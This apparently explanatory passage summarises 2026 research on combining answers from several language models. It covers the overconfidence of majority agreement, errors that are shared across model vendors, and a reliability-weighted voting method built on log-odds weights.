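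Strong agreement among repeated answers from one model can mislead in the same way. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 answers per question on graduate-level science. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The answers came from students' coursework, with no record of the exact model versions, but a smaller repeat with a known version showed similar overconfidence. In an exploratory check, GPT and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, so asking a model from another company doesn't guarantee an independent answer.

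Giving more accurate models more weight can improve a vote. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, estimated each model's reliability without an answer key. Their method guesses the right answers from the models' responses, measures how often each model supported those answers, and uses the results to make better guesses. It repeats this until the estimates settle. When a pool of models gives two different answers to a question, the weight of a model with estimated reliability r is

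w = ln(r / (1 − r))

A model with 80% reliability gets a weight of 1.39 and one with 60% gets 0.41, so one 80% model outweighs three 60% models. With nine small models and 1,560 questions, this method got 76.9% right, compared with 75.0% for the best single model and about 63% for a plain majority vote. More than half of the improvement over the majority vote came from using the probabilities each model gave to several answers, and the rest came from the weights.

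The method assumes that, among questions with the same right answer, models make errors independently. If several models share a mistake, their agreement can make them look more reliable than they are. With checked answers, a tester can avoid this problem by counting how often the majority was right when all the models agreed and when they split. Checked answers also show whether one model is accurate enough to use alone. On competition maths problems, *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that replacing a weaker model's majority answer with another model's answer could improve accuracy, but didn't establish that this was better than using the more accurate model.
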